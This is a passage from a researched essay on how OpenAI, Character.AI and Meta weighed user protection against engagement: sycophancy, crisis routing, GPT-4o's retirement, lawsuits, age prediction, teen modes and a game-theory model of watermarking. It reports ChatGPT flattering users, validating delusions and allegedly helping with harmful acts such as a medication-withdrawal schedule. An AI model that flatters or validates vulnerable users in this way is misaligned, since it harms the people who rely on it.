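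By December, Altman had raised the alert level to "code red". Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reports that Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, while use of ChatGPT had been flat since the summer. In his memo, Altman asked for "better use of user signals", which Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* took as a sign that ChatGPT might become more sycophantic. The phrase alone doesn't show that, because a company can learn from users' ratings and still block models that fail a sycophancy test. OpenAI had promised after April to run such tests before each release.

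It is hard to tell how much the safeguards reduced use. Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his partner works at Anthropic, writes that making the model less sycophantic reduced engagement. BGR's *ChatGPT Will Support Adult Content In December* cites a report that OpenAI told investors in October that time spent in the app had fallen slightly after it began restricting content in August. But GPT-5 also came out in August, and Gemini was growing fast. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* attributes ChatGPT's slower growth that autumn to both competition and the reaction against GPT-5. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says that OpenAI also missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Still, OpenAI had some reason to think that protection reduced use when it set the 5% goal.

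### Break reminders, routing and less agreeable replies

OpenAI and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had already surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people recruited to use the chatbot daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because lonely people may talk to a chatbot more.

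OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, after the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide, sued the company. It also said that harmful replies sometimes got through because a classifier underestimated how serious a message was. Break reminders might reduce heavy use and also end conversations before the safeguards weaken, but OpenAI has not published figures showing whether they do either.

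Routing is a more forceful measure. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported on 2 September that ChatGPT was beginning to pass some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models apply OpenAI's safety rules more consistently. OpenAI also introduced parental controls, planned age prediction, and retrained GPT-5 to contradict delusions and to encourage people who rely on it emotionally to spend time with others.

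In October, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how common crises were and how much the retraining had helped:

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages showing signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in poor replies in actual use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
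| Good replies in a hard automated test, August version of GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Good replies in the same test, October version | 92% | 91% | 97% |
| Fewer poor replies than GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

Of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Some people are counted in more than one group. Many would have been in crisis without ChatGPT, so the figures measure how many vulnerable people use the chatbot, not how many it has harmed.

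The improvements are probably real, but their size depends on OpenAI's own definition of a good reply. Clinicians judging the same replies agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with Common Sense Media, also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at recognising mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that emerged over many exchanges. The MIT lab found that GPT-5 still struggled with people who felt addicted to chatbots.

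As with AI text classifiers, a larger share of flags are wrong when real cases are rarer. Only about one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania, so if a classifier caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the rest, about eleven of every twelve flags would be wrong. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease and says it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases.

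A false positive here usually does much less damage than an accusation of cheating. Someone writing a novel about a breakdown may get a cautious reply and a helpline number. But Platformer observed that in Altman's public question sessions, refusals of harmless requests seemed to upset users more than safety concerns did. In January 2026, OpenAI promised to reduce "preachy" replies.

A later safeguard suggests that ChatGPT can protect users without annoying most of them. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when a serious risk arises. On the default model of May 2026, safe responses in difficult test cases improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference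 between replies with and without the summaries. Like Google's test of its text watermark, this comparison of replies didn't measure whether anyone left. But a safeguard that acts only in rare conversations should reduce use far less than a colder personality, which everyone notices.

### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

When GPT-5 came out in August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o. Some users said that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* points out that the industry had judged new models mostly by test scores and had thought little about what it meant to replace one that people used for companionship.

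At a public question session in late October, questions about GPT-4o outnumbered all others. Altman said the model was harming some users, but promised that paying adults could keep it for now. Three months later, OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026.

OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons in the announcement: newer models now offered the warmth that people had missed, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. People briefed on the decision gave another reason to the *Journal*, whose report To Vima carried. They said officials had stated in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain.

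The 0.1% figure understates how much people wanted the model, because free users couldn't use it and subscribers had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. Fortune (2026) put the number of users at about 100,000, based on 100 million daily users, while the *Journal* reported that it could be hundreds of thousands. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, including one that called for Altman's retirement instead of the model's. If 100,000 subscribers paying $20 a month had all cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $24 million a year.

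Some of these people had serious reasons to object. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, said that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt. But the Human Line Project, a support group, said that most of the 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions it had collected involved GPT-4o. The model was also ChatGPT's default for a long time, so those cases don't show how much more dangerous it was than others. Nobody has counted how many people GPT-4o helped and how many it harmed.

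### Delay and accepted costs

Growth clearly influenced the release of HH, since OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than the testers' warning. Neglect explains the missing sycophancy test better than growth does. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022, and running one would not have driven away any users. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process.

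OpenAI also had reason to foresee the danger. In 2020 its staff argued over Replika, a companion app built on its technology, whose users became deeply attached to their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told the *Times* that some harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". The company eventually parted ways with Replika, but by 2025 its own chatbot was behaving like a friend to far more people.

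The main argument that OpenAI accepted some loss of engagement to protect users is that it made two choices with GPT-5 that a company concerned only with return visits would not have made. It gave hundreds of millions of people a less validating chatbot and never gave free users GPT-4o back. It also kept routing distressed users to safer models, even when they had deliberately chosen a different one.

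But OpenAI reversed part of the change for paying customers, even though the press had already reported cases of delusions. In mid-October Altman said that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could let ChatGPT be friendlier again, with a choice of personalities and, later, erotica for adults. OpenAI retired GPT-4o only after most of its users had moved on, when it risked losing few customers. Concern for growth seems to have affected how long the riskier model stayed available more than whether OpenAI built safeguards.

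### Lawsuits and the states

OpenAI is the main defendant in these cases, whereas no AI lab was sued over false accusations of cheating. It faced five wrongful-death suits by November 2025, and in early 2026 a California judge consolidated 13 cases involving suicides, suicide attempts, mental breakdowns and at least one killing. By October there were dozens of private suits. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three more that month, one over the death of a 15-year-old. Later that month, the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had designed a schedule for her to come off the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

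Governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida was the first US state to do so, in June 2026, and British Columbia followed in September. On 14 October the attorneys general of Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and spend more time with it. The eight states want changes to the product, penalties and damages.

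In its post-mortems, OpenAI says the model became sycophantic by accident, which partly contradicts the states' claim about design. OpenAI also says that testers had doubts about the update and that it released the update anyway. The states' other main claim is that OpenAI misled consumers about safety and didn't adequately disclose known risks. That claim doesn't depend on whether OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose.

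Fear of liability gives OpenAI a reason to add protection, though it can also be a reason to withhold a detector. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, notes that the suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety. The $24 million a year from people who still loved GPT-4o is trivial by comparison. Plaintiffs' lawyers say their cases pushed OpenAI to act. They may be right about the timing, but OpenAI's head of safety systems was already presenting work on vulnerable users to colleagues in June 2025, two months before the Raine family sued.

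In its reply to the eight states, OpenAI pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for different ages, which it said many other AI products lack. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) also quotes OpenAI as wanting policies that cover "the entire AI industry — not just one company". This fits the first-mover explanation, but any company facing lawsuits from ten governments might ask for the same.

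## Age checks and limits for minors

An age check can lose a company more users than a break reminder can, because it restricts people who want to keep using the product. Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters, decided in October 2025 to end these conversations for everyone under 18. OpenAI lets teenagers use ChatGPT but gives them a more restricted version. Meta employees wanted parents to be able to turn off the company's chatbots, and court documents suggest that its leaders refused.

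### Character.AI's ban

Character.AI announced on 29 October 2025 that it would ban minors from open-ended chat. According to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*, minors could at first still chat for two hours a day, and the company would reduce that limit until the ban took full effect by 25 November. Teenagers could still make videos, stories and streams with the characters, but they lost the conversations, which were the main reason to use the app.

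Character.AI faced lawsuits before it banned children from talking to its chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after forming sexual relationships with chatbots on the app. His family sued in October 2024, and Character.AI introduced changes to block sexual conversations with minors the same day, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. More families sued over the following year. By the time of the ban, the FTC had also opened an inquiry into how chatbots interact with minors (Fortune, 2025). Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) attributes the ban to the lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers, while the company cited feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents.

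To enforce the ban, Character.AI built a model that estimates a user's age partly from the type of characters they talk to, according to *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. It combines the model with outside services such as the identity verifier Persona. The model could mistake an adult who enjoys cartoon characters for a child, or a teenager with more adult tastes for an adult. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reports that child safety advocates praised the ban, but that the planned age checks raised questions.

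Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of the app's 1,000 users are minors. A perfect check would end chat for only those 100. A check that also wrongly flagged 3% of the adults would shut out 27 more users. They could get back in by proving their age, but some wouldn't bother. A fall in total traffic after the ban would therefore include some lost adults, as well as anyone who happened to leave for a rival in the same months.

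Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said he hoped the ban "raises the bar for everybody else". The first-mover problem did not stop the company from acting before its rivals, probably because the lawsuits made waiting look more expensive than losing teenage users. Once it had given up those users, it also had a commercial reason to want other companies to do the same.

### How ChatGPT estimates a user's age

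OpenAI started using age prediction in ChatGPT on 20 January 2026. Teenagers who gave their real age at sign-up already got extra protections, so the new system was mainly for teenagers who hadn't given it. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the signals the model uses, including how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time and the age they gave. The model may also consider the general topics the person discusses. If OpenAI isn't confident about someone's age, it applies the under-18 protections.

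Since August 2026 those protections have been part of ChatGPT for Teens, a set of restrictions and study tools that OpenAI turns on for users it believes are 13 to 17. *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes break reminders, limits on sensitive content and a rule that the chatbot should not use romantic language or encourage emotional dependence. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable and receive alerts in some high-risk situations, but they can't read the conversations.

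An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor keeps the account but loses access to some content and features. For example, ChatGPT reduces graphic violence and won't take part in sexual, romantic or violent role play. In *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, OpenAI says it emails adults it has moved into the teen version and invites them to verify their age through Persona. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both. If Persona confirms that the person is an adult, OpenAI removes the restrictions and stops predicting that person's age. An adult who doesn't want to verify can keep using the teen version.

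OpenAI shows no ads in accounts that it predicts belong to minors. It may therefore lose advertising revenue when it mistakes an adult for a minor, and gain some when it mistakes a minor for an adult. This gives OpenAI a financial reason to prefer the second mistake, although nothing published shows that advertising influenced how it set up its age-prediction system.

### Where to set the threshold

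The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that OpenAI's age-check system at times mistook about 12% of minors for adults. Roughly 100 million minors use ChatGPT each week, so that rate would mean 12 million minors treated as adults. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*, OpenAI told the *Journal* that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be foolproof.

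The opposite error, treating an adult as a minor, is harder to estimate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode, but complaints can't show the share of adults affected. OpenAI's announcement and help page give no rate for either error. The *Financial Times* reported an overall error rate of about 10%, which doesn't separate the two.

As with a watermark detector, the threshold trades one error against the other. Suppose that the system gives every account a score, and that adults' scores follow a normal curve. Minors' scores follow the same curve, but with an average three standard deviations higher. ChatGPT switches to teen mode when the score passes a threshold t, measured in standard deviations above the adult average. Then

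share of minors missed = Φ(t − 3)

share of adults flagged = 1 − Φ(t)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal curve that lies below x. For 100 million minors and 900 million adults, three possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | Minors missed | Adults treated as minors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.83 | 12% (12 million) | 3.4% (30 million) |
| 1.36 | 5% (5 million) | 8.7% (78 million) |
| 0.95 | 2% (2 million) | 17.1% (154 million) |

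Lowering the threshold from 1.83 to 1.36 protects 7 million more minors and misclassifies 48 million more adults, about seven adults for each extra minor. Lowering it one more step protects another 3 million minors and misclassifies another 76 million adults, about 25 for each extra minor. Because adults far outnumber minors, about a quarter of the flagged accounts belong to adults even at the highest threshold, and about three in five do at the lowest.

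If each adult would have brought in $5 a year from ads (another invented figure), the first step would cost OpenAI about $240 million a year, minus whatever it regained as people verified their age. A better model would reduce both errors. Asking everyone for ID would too, but it would inconvenience every adult instead of a few.

An adult wrongly flagged as a minor can often correct the error with a selfie, so OpenAI can justify a higher false positive rate for age prediction than for a detector of AI-written essays.

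### Testing the teen version

In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, published the results of testing ChatGPT with more than 4,000 prompts. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports that over a week testers used accounts registered to adults to send about 1,000 prompts on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never switched these accounts to the teen version, even after testers repeatedly wrote that they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it.

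According to *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), OpenAI replied that it deliberately relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks to make a prediction. It adds some weaker protections in the meantime. A week-long test therefore can't show that the system would never have identified these account holders as minors. It is also sensible not to act on a single statement, since an adult may type "I'm 13" in a story or while asking a question for a child. But two weeks is a long time for a 13-year-old to use the adult version, and OpenAI could at least ask users who repeatedly say they are 13 to verify their age.

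The Institute also tested more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour without triggering a parental alert. OpenAI said much of this testing took place before the accounts had finished linking, which can take several hours. Fowler replied that alerts also failed well after those first hours. The Institute received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive topics, so the feature seems to work better for ongoing problems than for a sudden crisis.

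ChatGPT also recommended help less often after the teen version launched. Among prompts that clinical reviewers thought called for crisis resources, the share of replies naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and referrals to a specific kind of medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. OpenAI says its own larger-scale data shows more hotline information reaching under-18s over the same period. Both could be true if ChatGPT showed hotlines to more teenagers overall but missed more of those who needed them. The Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* discloses that some of the Institute's funding comes from AI companies whose products it reviews, so it is hard to tell whether it is biased against OpenAI.

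Parents can set Study Hours, during which ChatGPT starts new chats by guiding a student through a problem. The Institute found that a teenager could get out of this by deleting the "@study" prefix. OpenAI told Axios that it had intended this, after consulting education experts and teenagers. A strict lock would have annoyed students with ordinary questions, but a parent who turns on Study Hours may well assume that a teenager can't get around it.

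### The postponed adult mode

Age prediction was also supposed to let OpenAI relax its rules for adults. Sam Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, and OpenAI planned to launch it in December. OpenAI then delayed it to the first quarter of 2026, and in March postponed it without setting a new date. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that there was still no date.

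Errors in age prediction mattered more for erotica than for the teen version. A minor whom the system mistakes for an adult is no worse off when OpenAI adds protections for teens, but gains access to sexual conversations when the company removes restrictions for adults. A 12% miss rate could therefore be acceptable for the January launch and unacceptable for erotica two months later.

Better age prediction would not have solved every problem with OpenAI's plan for an erotic ChatGPT. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that when engineers trained models on data that included sexual content, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. OpenAI's council of wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan in January, but OpenAI had told them it would go ahead anyway. The advisers expected minors to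 get around the age checks and worried that adults would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside", according to the *Financial Times*. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) adds that investors were alarmed after xAI's Grok generated child sexual abuse material. Altman had suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue, so OpenAI gave up something it hoped would attract users. But if the investors were right about the small upside, it gave up little by waiting, and the delay is weak evidence that it would put safety ahead of a large gain.

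### The debate inside Meta

Much of what the public knows about Meta's decisions comes from a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, who accuses the company of failing to stop sexual material and propositions from reaching children on Facebook and Instagram. In January 2026 the state released a filing with internal messages about Meta's chatbots. The state says the messages show that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected advice from its own safety staff, according to a Reuters story republished by the Philippine broadcaster DZRH.

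According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, one Meta employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off" but that the leaders of the generative AI group had resisted. The employee attributed the resistance to a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Other messages from March 2024 describe the same opposition at a time when Meta was working on romantic chatbots that under-18s could use.

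Storyboard18, an Indian business publication, describes a summary of a February 2024 meeting. According to the summary, Zuckerberg wanted fewer restrictions on AI companions than the safety teams proposed and favoured "choice and non-censorship", but still wanted to block sexually explicit conversations for younger teenagers. Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, supported stopping adults from creating underage romantic companions because she thought such companions sexualised minors.

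Zuckerberg didn't write any of the disclosed messages, so they show only what employees understood his position to be. They also support part of Meta's defence, since he reportedly opposed explicit conversations with younger teenagers. The evidence is stronger on parental controls, which employees described him as opposing in more than one exchange. A control that parents had to turn on would have affected only some families, so the refusal is harder to explain as a way to avoid wrongly restricting adults. Losing teenage users is one possible motive, but the reason given in the messages quoted in the press is a preference for choice.

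Fortune (2026) reported in April that New Mexico wanted a court to appoint a child safety monitor for at least five years, at Meta's expense. The monitor could investigate Meta's internal systems and hear confidentially from employees. Meta replied that the state's demands would "infringe on parental rights and stifle free expression", and that focusing on one platform ignored the hundreds of other apps teenagers use. The point about other apps is fair, since a teenager can easily move to another. The parental rights argument is awkward given Meta's refusal to give parents a switch, though the state was asking for much more than that.

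Meta later changed course. It announced parental controls for its AI characters in October 2025, and in January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to those characters until a new version was ready.

### Privacy and lost access to help

An adult who appeals an age prediction has to give personal information to correct someone else's mistake. TechRadar found that this bothered many users more than the extra step did. When OpenAI announced the system, it admitted that asking for ID was "a privacy compromise for adults" but called it "a worthy tradeoff", as quoted in 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

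OpenAI limits what it learns from an appeal. It says Persona deletes the selfie or ID within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an estimated age. Users can cover the number on their ID. These limits reduce the harm if someone breaks into OpenAI's systems, but users still have to trust Persona.

People who never appeal give up some privacy too, because OpenAI analyses when and how they use ChatGPT. The main way to stop this analysis is to verify one's age with Persona, so users must accept one or the other. Still, age prediction spares most adults from showing ID, which a universal check would require.

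Restrictions can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. A bioethics professor at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that some teenagers might be at risk of self-harm or suicide when Character.AI cut off their chats, and asked the state to issue a public service announcement (KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*). The warning drew on the case of Setzer, who became despondent after his mother took his phone away. She later interpreted his state as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. Character.AI responded to this kind of risk by phasing in the ban over nearly four weeks. That gives teenagers time to adjust, but those most attached to a character may also need help from a person.

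OpenAI avoids a sudden loss of users by keeping teenagers on ChatGPT, and argues that they benefit from help with schoolwork outside class. Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to keep them off until the protections work. The case for a ban is strongest for teenagers in crisis, since the chatbot missed more than a quarter of the referrals reviewers thought necessary. But a ban would also take useful help away from students who only want to learn algebra and may never face that harm.

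### Which steps came before legal pressure

Meta's employees were asking for parental controls by March 2024, seven months before Setzer's family sued Character.AI. Meta's leaders didn't agree to them until well after chatbot lawsuits had become common. Character.AI made its first changes on the day it was sued and ended open-ended chat for minors a year later, with more suits pending. OpenAI introduced parental controls and announced age prediction in September 2025, the month after Adam Raine's parents sued. All three companies adopted their main limits under legal pressure. This timing doesn't prove that lawsuits caused each decision, because an age-prediction model takes months to build and Raine's death would have been a reason to act even without a suit.

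After the first lawsuits, California passed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots. The governor signed it on 13 October 2025, about two weeks before Character.AI announced its ban, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators of chatbots that can meet a person's social needs must have a procedure for dealing with users' suicidal thoughts. When they know that a user is a minor, they must also say that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. A person harmed by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

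SB 243 doesn't require companies to ban minors or estimate users' ages, so Character.AI and OpenAI both went further than the law required. Its extra duties apply only to users the operator knows are minors, which could discourage age checks. A company that checks will identify more minors, and must then give them the reminders and protections that a competitor can omit if it doesn't check.

The GUARD Act, a bill that US senators from both parties introduced in October 2025, would have required companies to verify users' ages and bar minors from AI companions. Companies that knowingly gave children chatbots capable of sexual content would have faced criminal penalties. Under such a law, companies could no longer keep teenage users by not asking their age, but every adult who wanted a companion chatbot would also have to prove their age.

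## Why no company wants to go first

Under a law like the GUARD Act, no company could win users by skipping a safeguard that its rivals had to adopt. Without such a law, each company has to guess what the others will do. A simple model with two companies shows how both can end up without a feature that would benefit both.

Companies A and B each start with a value of 100, and each decides whether to mark its AI output. The numbers are illustrative.

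- A company that marks alone loses 10. Its rival gains 8, because some users switch, and the other 2 vanish because some people use AI less.
- If both mark, nobody can avoid marks by switching, so each company loses only 2.
- Each company that marks adds a trust benefit, g, to both companies, because people trust AI products more when they can find out what AI made.

| Who marks | A's value | B's value | Values if g = 3 |
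|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 100 | 100 and 100 |
| Only A | 90 + g | 108 + g | 93 and 111 |
| Both | 98 + 2g | 98 + 2g | 104 and 104 |

With g = 3, each company has 104 if both mark and 100 if neither does, so both would prefer that both mark. But A is better off by 7 without marks whatever B does. It has 100 instead of 93 if B doesn't mark, and 111 instead of 104 if B does. The same is true for B, so neither company marks and both stay at 100.

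The same comparison works for any g. If the rival doesn't mark, a company does better by leaving out the marks when 100 > 90 + g. If the rival does mark, the company does better by leaving them out when 108 + g > 98 + 2g. Both conditions reduce to g < 10. Both companies do better if they both mark than if neither does when 98 + 2g > 100, or g > 1. When g is between 1 and 10, the companies are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma.

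A fine can solve this problem. If a company expects to pay F for leaving out the marks, marking is the better choice when F is greater than 10 − g, whatever the rival does. With g = 3, an expected fine of 8 is enough. Both companies then mark, reach 104, and pay no fine, so each has a selfish reason to ask for regulation.

### When the companies have nothing to coordinate on

If g is below 1, the companies have no such reason. With g = 0.5, marking together leaves each at 99, which is worse than the 100 each gets if neither marks. Better communication, trust or a perfectly enforceable contract wouldn't help, because the companies would agree to leave the marks out. Only outside pressure works, such as a law, lawsuits or large customers who refuse unmarked output. An expected fine above 9.5 would make both companies mark, but they would have good reason to oppose the law or lobby for a weak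 version of it.

The law could still be worth having, because the model leaves out teachers, readers and everyone else who benefits from marks without paying for them. If marks were worth 5 to these people, the two companies would lose 2 between them, but society would gain 3 overall.

Text watermarks may well belong in this category. A mark can hardly increase the public's trust if the public can't check it, and in late 2026 ordinary readers couldn't check text from Gemini, Claude or ChatGPT. Opening the detectors to the public would increase g, but a company that was alone in marking its text would also lose more users, because they would have more to fear from the mark. The benefit is probably larger for images, which have public detectors. Nobody has measured g for either, so this is a guess.

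### What makes cooperation easier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed a related problem when all three worked at OpenAI. They were concerned that companies racing to build AI would spend too little on safety. They call this a collective action problem, meaning that everyone would be better off if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. They list five factors that make cooperation more likely, which translate easily to marks:

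- High trust: each company expects the other to mark.
- Shared upside: both gain a lot if both mark.
- Low exposure: marking alone costs little.
- Low advantage: a company gains little by staying unmarked when its rival marks.
- Shared downside: both suffer if neither marks.

Trust alone changes nothing in the two-company model, because A does better by 10 − g without marks, whatever it believes about B. Trust matters more if the advantage of staying unmarked is small. Suppose the unmarked company gains only 2 from its rival's marks instead of 8, and g is 5. A company that marks alone then has 95 and its rival has 107, while each has 108 if both mark. Each company now wants to mark as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and it is much easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma.

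"Nobody wants to go first" describes a stag hunt, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma a company doesn't want to go second either. OpenAI decided to watermark ChatGPT's text only in the EU, even though Google and Anthropic had already gone first. That looks more like a prisoner's dilemma, although OpenAI gave another reason for its decision.

Real companies also make this choice repeatedly, which Askell and colleagues think generally helps. Suppose g is 3 and both companies mark. If A drops its marks, it gains 7 until B notices and does the same. Both then have 100 instead of 104, so A loses 4 in every later period and is worse off after two such periods. The threat of losing the rival's cooperation can therefore keep both companies marking without a fine.

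This works only if B can tell what A is doing. B would notice a missing visible label within a day, but a weak text watermark is less obvious. Nemecek and colleagues point out that nobody outside a company can inspect how strongly it applies its watermark, or when its software switches the watermark off because the text is too predictable. A company could therefore sign a pledge and still mark its text very faintly. Independent audits would make this harder, though a company can prepare for a known test. Nemecek and colleagues cite Volkswagen, whose diesel engines passed the standard laboratory test for years until a third party tested them on the road.

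Even a company that expects to lose no users may prefer to let another company go first and find the problems. Askell and colleagues note that late entrants to a market can learn from the first company's research and act when the regulations are clearer. Anthropic, for example, was able to adapt a watermark that Google had already published and tested on millions of replies.

### Pledges and industry bodies

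A voluntary pledge changes the two-company model only if a company loses something by breaking it. The White House commitments of 2023 covered audio and visual content, and companies started marking images but mostly left text unmarked. The pledge may have caused this, or the companies may have promised only what they were already willing to do.

Nemecek and colleagues are sceptical of pledges because a company can improve its reputation by announcing a watermark that nobody can verify. They also argue that political reversals make companies reluctant to invest in watermarking. In 2025, for example, the Trump administration revoked an executive order that had called for provenance tools.

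Industry bodies can make a pledge harder to break. Askell and colleagues compare Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's programme, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants. The nuclear body has the better reputation, possibly because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can monitor it and impose real penalties. The EU's Code of Practice has similar backing from Article 50.

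The best-known industry body for advanced AI is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes the Forum's safety research fund and its arrangement for sharing information between companies. Neither commits members to marking AI output. C2PA is more relevant because its shared format makes signed metadata cheaper to adopt, but rivals can still leave the metadata out.

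### Antitrust limits

Two companies in a prisoner's dilemma could try to escape it by signing a contract, but American antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output as illegal whatever their purpose. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms.

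Felstead applies these rules to a different safety measure, a pause in developing dangerous AI models, and examines four ways to arrange one:

| Arrangement | Antitrust risk | Equivalent for marks |
|---|---|---|
| Each company decides alone to pause | Low, because there is no agreement | A company marks on its own |
| Companies sign a contract to pause together | Considerable, because it looks like a restriction of output | Companies sign a contract to mark everything |
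| Companies use the same auditor and all pause if one model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor helps their case | A shared auditor tests every company's marks |
| A law requires the pause | None | Article 50 |

An agreement to mark should be less risky than an agreement to pause, because the companies would still sell as much AI as before. But private plaintiffs as well as governments can sue under antitrust law, and a customer could argue that the companies had conspired to remove a choice people wanted. Agreeing on a technical standard is safer, because courts weigh the benefits and harms of standard-setting instead of condemning it automatically. Companies can therefore agree more easily on how to mark than on whether everyone has to.

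Uncertainty about antitrust law can deter companies from cooperating even when it would be legal. In 2024 Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination the law allows. But antitrust law is a poor explanation for the delays in marking text, because no company needed a rival's agreement to start. OpenAI attributed its own delay to concerns about evasion, stigma and errors. Rivals have also cooperated. OpenAI adopted Google's image watermark, and in 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models.

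### Making a watermark worth having

If watermarking hurts a company more than it helps, another solution is to find uses for watermarks that benefit the people who have to accept them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that poorly aligned incentives are the most basic obstacle to watermarking text. They name four barriers: the risk of losing users to rivals that don't watermark, disputes over who controls the detector, weak resistance to editing, and the failure to account for the user's own contribution. Their 2026 version no longer lists resistance to editing as one of the main barriers.

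Liu and colleagues expected regulation to be slow and insufficient on its own, partly because people can turn to companies in unregulated regions or run models themselves. Article 50 has since led Anthropic and OpenAI to mark text, which is more than voluntary incentives had achieved. But OpenAI limits its marking by region, which leaves the kind of gap Liu and colleagues expected.

They suggest several uses of watermarking that should meet less resistance. One is filtering training data, which may already have appealed to Google. Another is tracing leaks. A business may want watermarks in its confidential documents for this purpose, which would give it a reason to choose a product that adds them.

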